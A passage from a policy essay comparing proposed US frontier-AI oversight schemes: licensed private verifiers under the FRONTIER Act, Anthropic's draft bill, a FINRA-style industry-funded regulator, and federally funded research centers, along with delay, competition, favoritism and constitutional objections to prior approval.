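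The bill depends on an agreed test, because a developer has to know what the standard requires and a court has to be able to check whether the developer met it. On-site evaluators can invent new tests as a model changes, but the more they improvise, the harder it is for a company to know in advance whether it will pass.

### Private verifiers with a public license

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act start from the lack of an agreed test. The Washington Examiner column *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that Congress shouldn't simply pay CAISI to run the tests because "the tests don't exist yet". It says that nobody can say when testers have done enough to call a model safe, and that the science has to develop quickly. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes private verification, calls for "a competitive market of independent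 verifiers". If several verifiers try different methods, one may find a better test sooner than a single agency would.

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which Trahan wrote with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It was introduced on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties, seven weeks after the draft was published, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

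Under the July bill, the largest developers would have to undergo continuing assessments by licensed verifiers, who would judge whether the developer's own safety framework adequately reduced catastrophic risks, according to BillTrack50. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would write the rules and license the verifiers, much as OSHA oversees product laboratories. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes the bill for relying on this official for nearly everything while creating the office in a single line of its definitions and giving the official 180 days to set up the whole system.

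Under the June draft, every large frontier developer would have to hire at least one verifier, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Toaster makers also choose and pay their laboratory, but rival laboratories test toasters against a common standard. AI verifiers would develop their own methods, so an outsider could not easily tell a lenient verifier from one that had found a faster way to be thorough. This variety of methods is supposed to improve the science, but it also makes it easier for developers to shop for a favorable result. The regulator could reduce this problem by assigning verifiers to developers, or by having a second verifier repeat a sample of the tests.

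The lack of binding federal standards is a more basic weakness. In a September letter to Senate leaders, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute asked for mandatory standards set by "the government, not AI companies" and for compulsory, independent audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would provide the audits but not the standards, so a verifier would have to decide for itself how much remaining risk is acceptable, even though its client would prefer a lenient answer.

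Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The government could block only models that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

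Anthropic's draft and the MONITOR Act differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof. Suppose testers can't rule out that a model gives serious help to attackers, as happened with OpenAI's Astra in August. The MONITOR Act would let the regulator refuse approval until the developer resolved the doubt, while Anthropic's draft would let the model go on sale, because an unresolved doubt is not an imminent risk. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also reserved emergency orders for an imminent catastrophic risk, but it combined them with continuing assessments of the largest developers.

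Both designs therefore depend on officials being able to stop harm after it starts. An emergency order can shut off a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but not copies of published weights. A sensible version of this approach would require much stronger evidence before a developer publishes weights than before it sells access.

### A regulator that the industry pays for

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body under public supervision. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates American brokers. News reports have described a broadly similar Treasury plan.

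FINRA writes rules for brokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join, and their fees fund FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a public agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals from its decisions. An AI body that copied this closely would do all four jobs itself, but a public agency could overrule it on where to set the line and how to act on the result.

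A FINRA for AI is attractive because a private body can pay enough to hire people who would otherwise work for developers, and can change its tests without waiting for Congress to pass a budget. But FINRA has roughly 3,000 member firms, so no single broker matters much to its finances. If five AI companies shared the cost equally, each would provide a fifth of the budget. They would also be funding the body's work of setting the safety standard. The FDA's fee negotiations suggest that industry gains influence mainly by helping to decide what counts as evidence, and a FINRA for AI would give companies that influence by design. The government would still have to build its own expertise, because the public supervisor would need enough technical staff to recognize a weak standard.

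This body mainly produces standards, so the plan depends on the companies agreeing on a test. Applying one agreed test to every company would be a real improvement on separate company frameworks. If the companies can't agree, the body may settle for requirements that every member already meets.

Writers at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy research organization, argue for dividing the work more finely by separating test specifications, the infrastructure for running tests, and the evaluations. Somebody other than the evaluator would set details such as the number of attempts. One secure testing facility could also serve several evaluators, who could check one another's work. The design can't help much where experts don't yet know what to specify.

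The other design, Mingyan Liu's proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, would have federally funded research centers assess models and government agencies decide whether to authorize them. Universities and nonprofit organizations run many such centers under long-term government contracts, so the centers can pay staff more than an agency can and don't depend on the companies they assess. The arrangement resembles the European one for drugs, and officials could likewise use the technical advice to avoid responsibility for their decisions. This plan relies less on a settled test than the others do, because the centers could report probabilities and explain their doubts instead of issuing a pass or a fail. It still requires the model to stay unchanged long enough for two institutions to consider it in turn.

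### The case against an "FDA for AI"

Opponents of prior approval object first to delay. A drug company and the FDA can agree in advance on a trial that will settle whether to approve a drug, but AI testing has no natural stopping point, so a cautious official could always ask for one more test. Models that find software flaws help defenders as well as attackers, so delaying them would leave organizations such as hospitals unaware of flaws they could otherwise repair. Opponents also object that an American approval rule would not stop a foreign developer from publishing a comparable model.

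A regulator could answer part of this by approving access in stages, starting with organizations that defend important networks, and by working to a deadline. But agencies that approve a product early often have trouble getting the follow-up evidence they were promised. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. The objection about foreign models is the hardest to answer, though it is weaker while American developers are ahead, because holding back the most capable models then delays the danger everywhere.

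The second objection is that approval protects large companies from small ones, which can't afford the tests and lawyers. The July FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training at that threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Approval that cost $10 million would add 7 percent. A company that can pay for the training can probably pay for the approval, so a high threshold spares most start-ups. But as training methods improve, models below the threshold will be able to do what only larger ones can do today. Lowering the threshold to cover them would bring smaller companies under the rule.

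Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may work only when an industry has few enough companies for the regulator to watch. If so, the concentration that critics fear would be one of the conditions for success, which makes this objection harder for supporters of approval to answer. Established companies also have worries. NetChoice, a technology trade group, argues that even compulsory audits could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

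Libertarian writers would rather rely on lawsuits and a general duty of care. Carpenter and Ezell reply that approval and liability already operate side by side in medicine and elsewhere, so Congress doesn't have to choose. A Senate draft from September combined them by giving AI companies a duty of care and the federal government the power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also have overridden state laws. Liability alone is a poor remedy for the worst disasters because a company can't pay damages that exceed its own worth.

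Critics also fear that a president could use approval to reward friends and punish enemies. The events of June 2026 support this worry, but they weaken it as an argument against a statute because officials held models back without one. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. A law that requires published criteria, written reasons and an appeal would leave less room for favoritism than private letters and phone calls do. But the bills give the decision to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss at will. The director of the Bureau of Standards was in the same position when he nearly lost his job over a battery additive. An independent commission would be better protected, though the president's dismissal of an NRC commissioner in 2025 shows that this protection has weakened.

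The Constitution may limit some of these plans. American courts are especially suspicious of laws that make people get permission before they publish. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that the government could not require a license to publish encryption source code, partly because the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadlines. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the question stayed open. A developer could argue that model weights, like source code, are speech. The argument seems stronger for publishing weights than for selling a service that can break into networks, because such a service looks more like an ordinary product. Clear criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a judge would make any approval law easier to defend.

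Private regulators face a different constitutional problem, because Congress can't hand government power to a private body without public control over its use. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the Securities and Exchange Commission could review the decision. A FINRA-style body for AI could probably still test models and write draft standards. But a public official would likely have to review any decision to keep a model off the market before that decision took effect.
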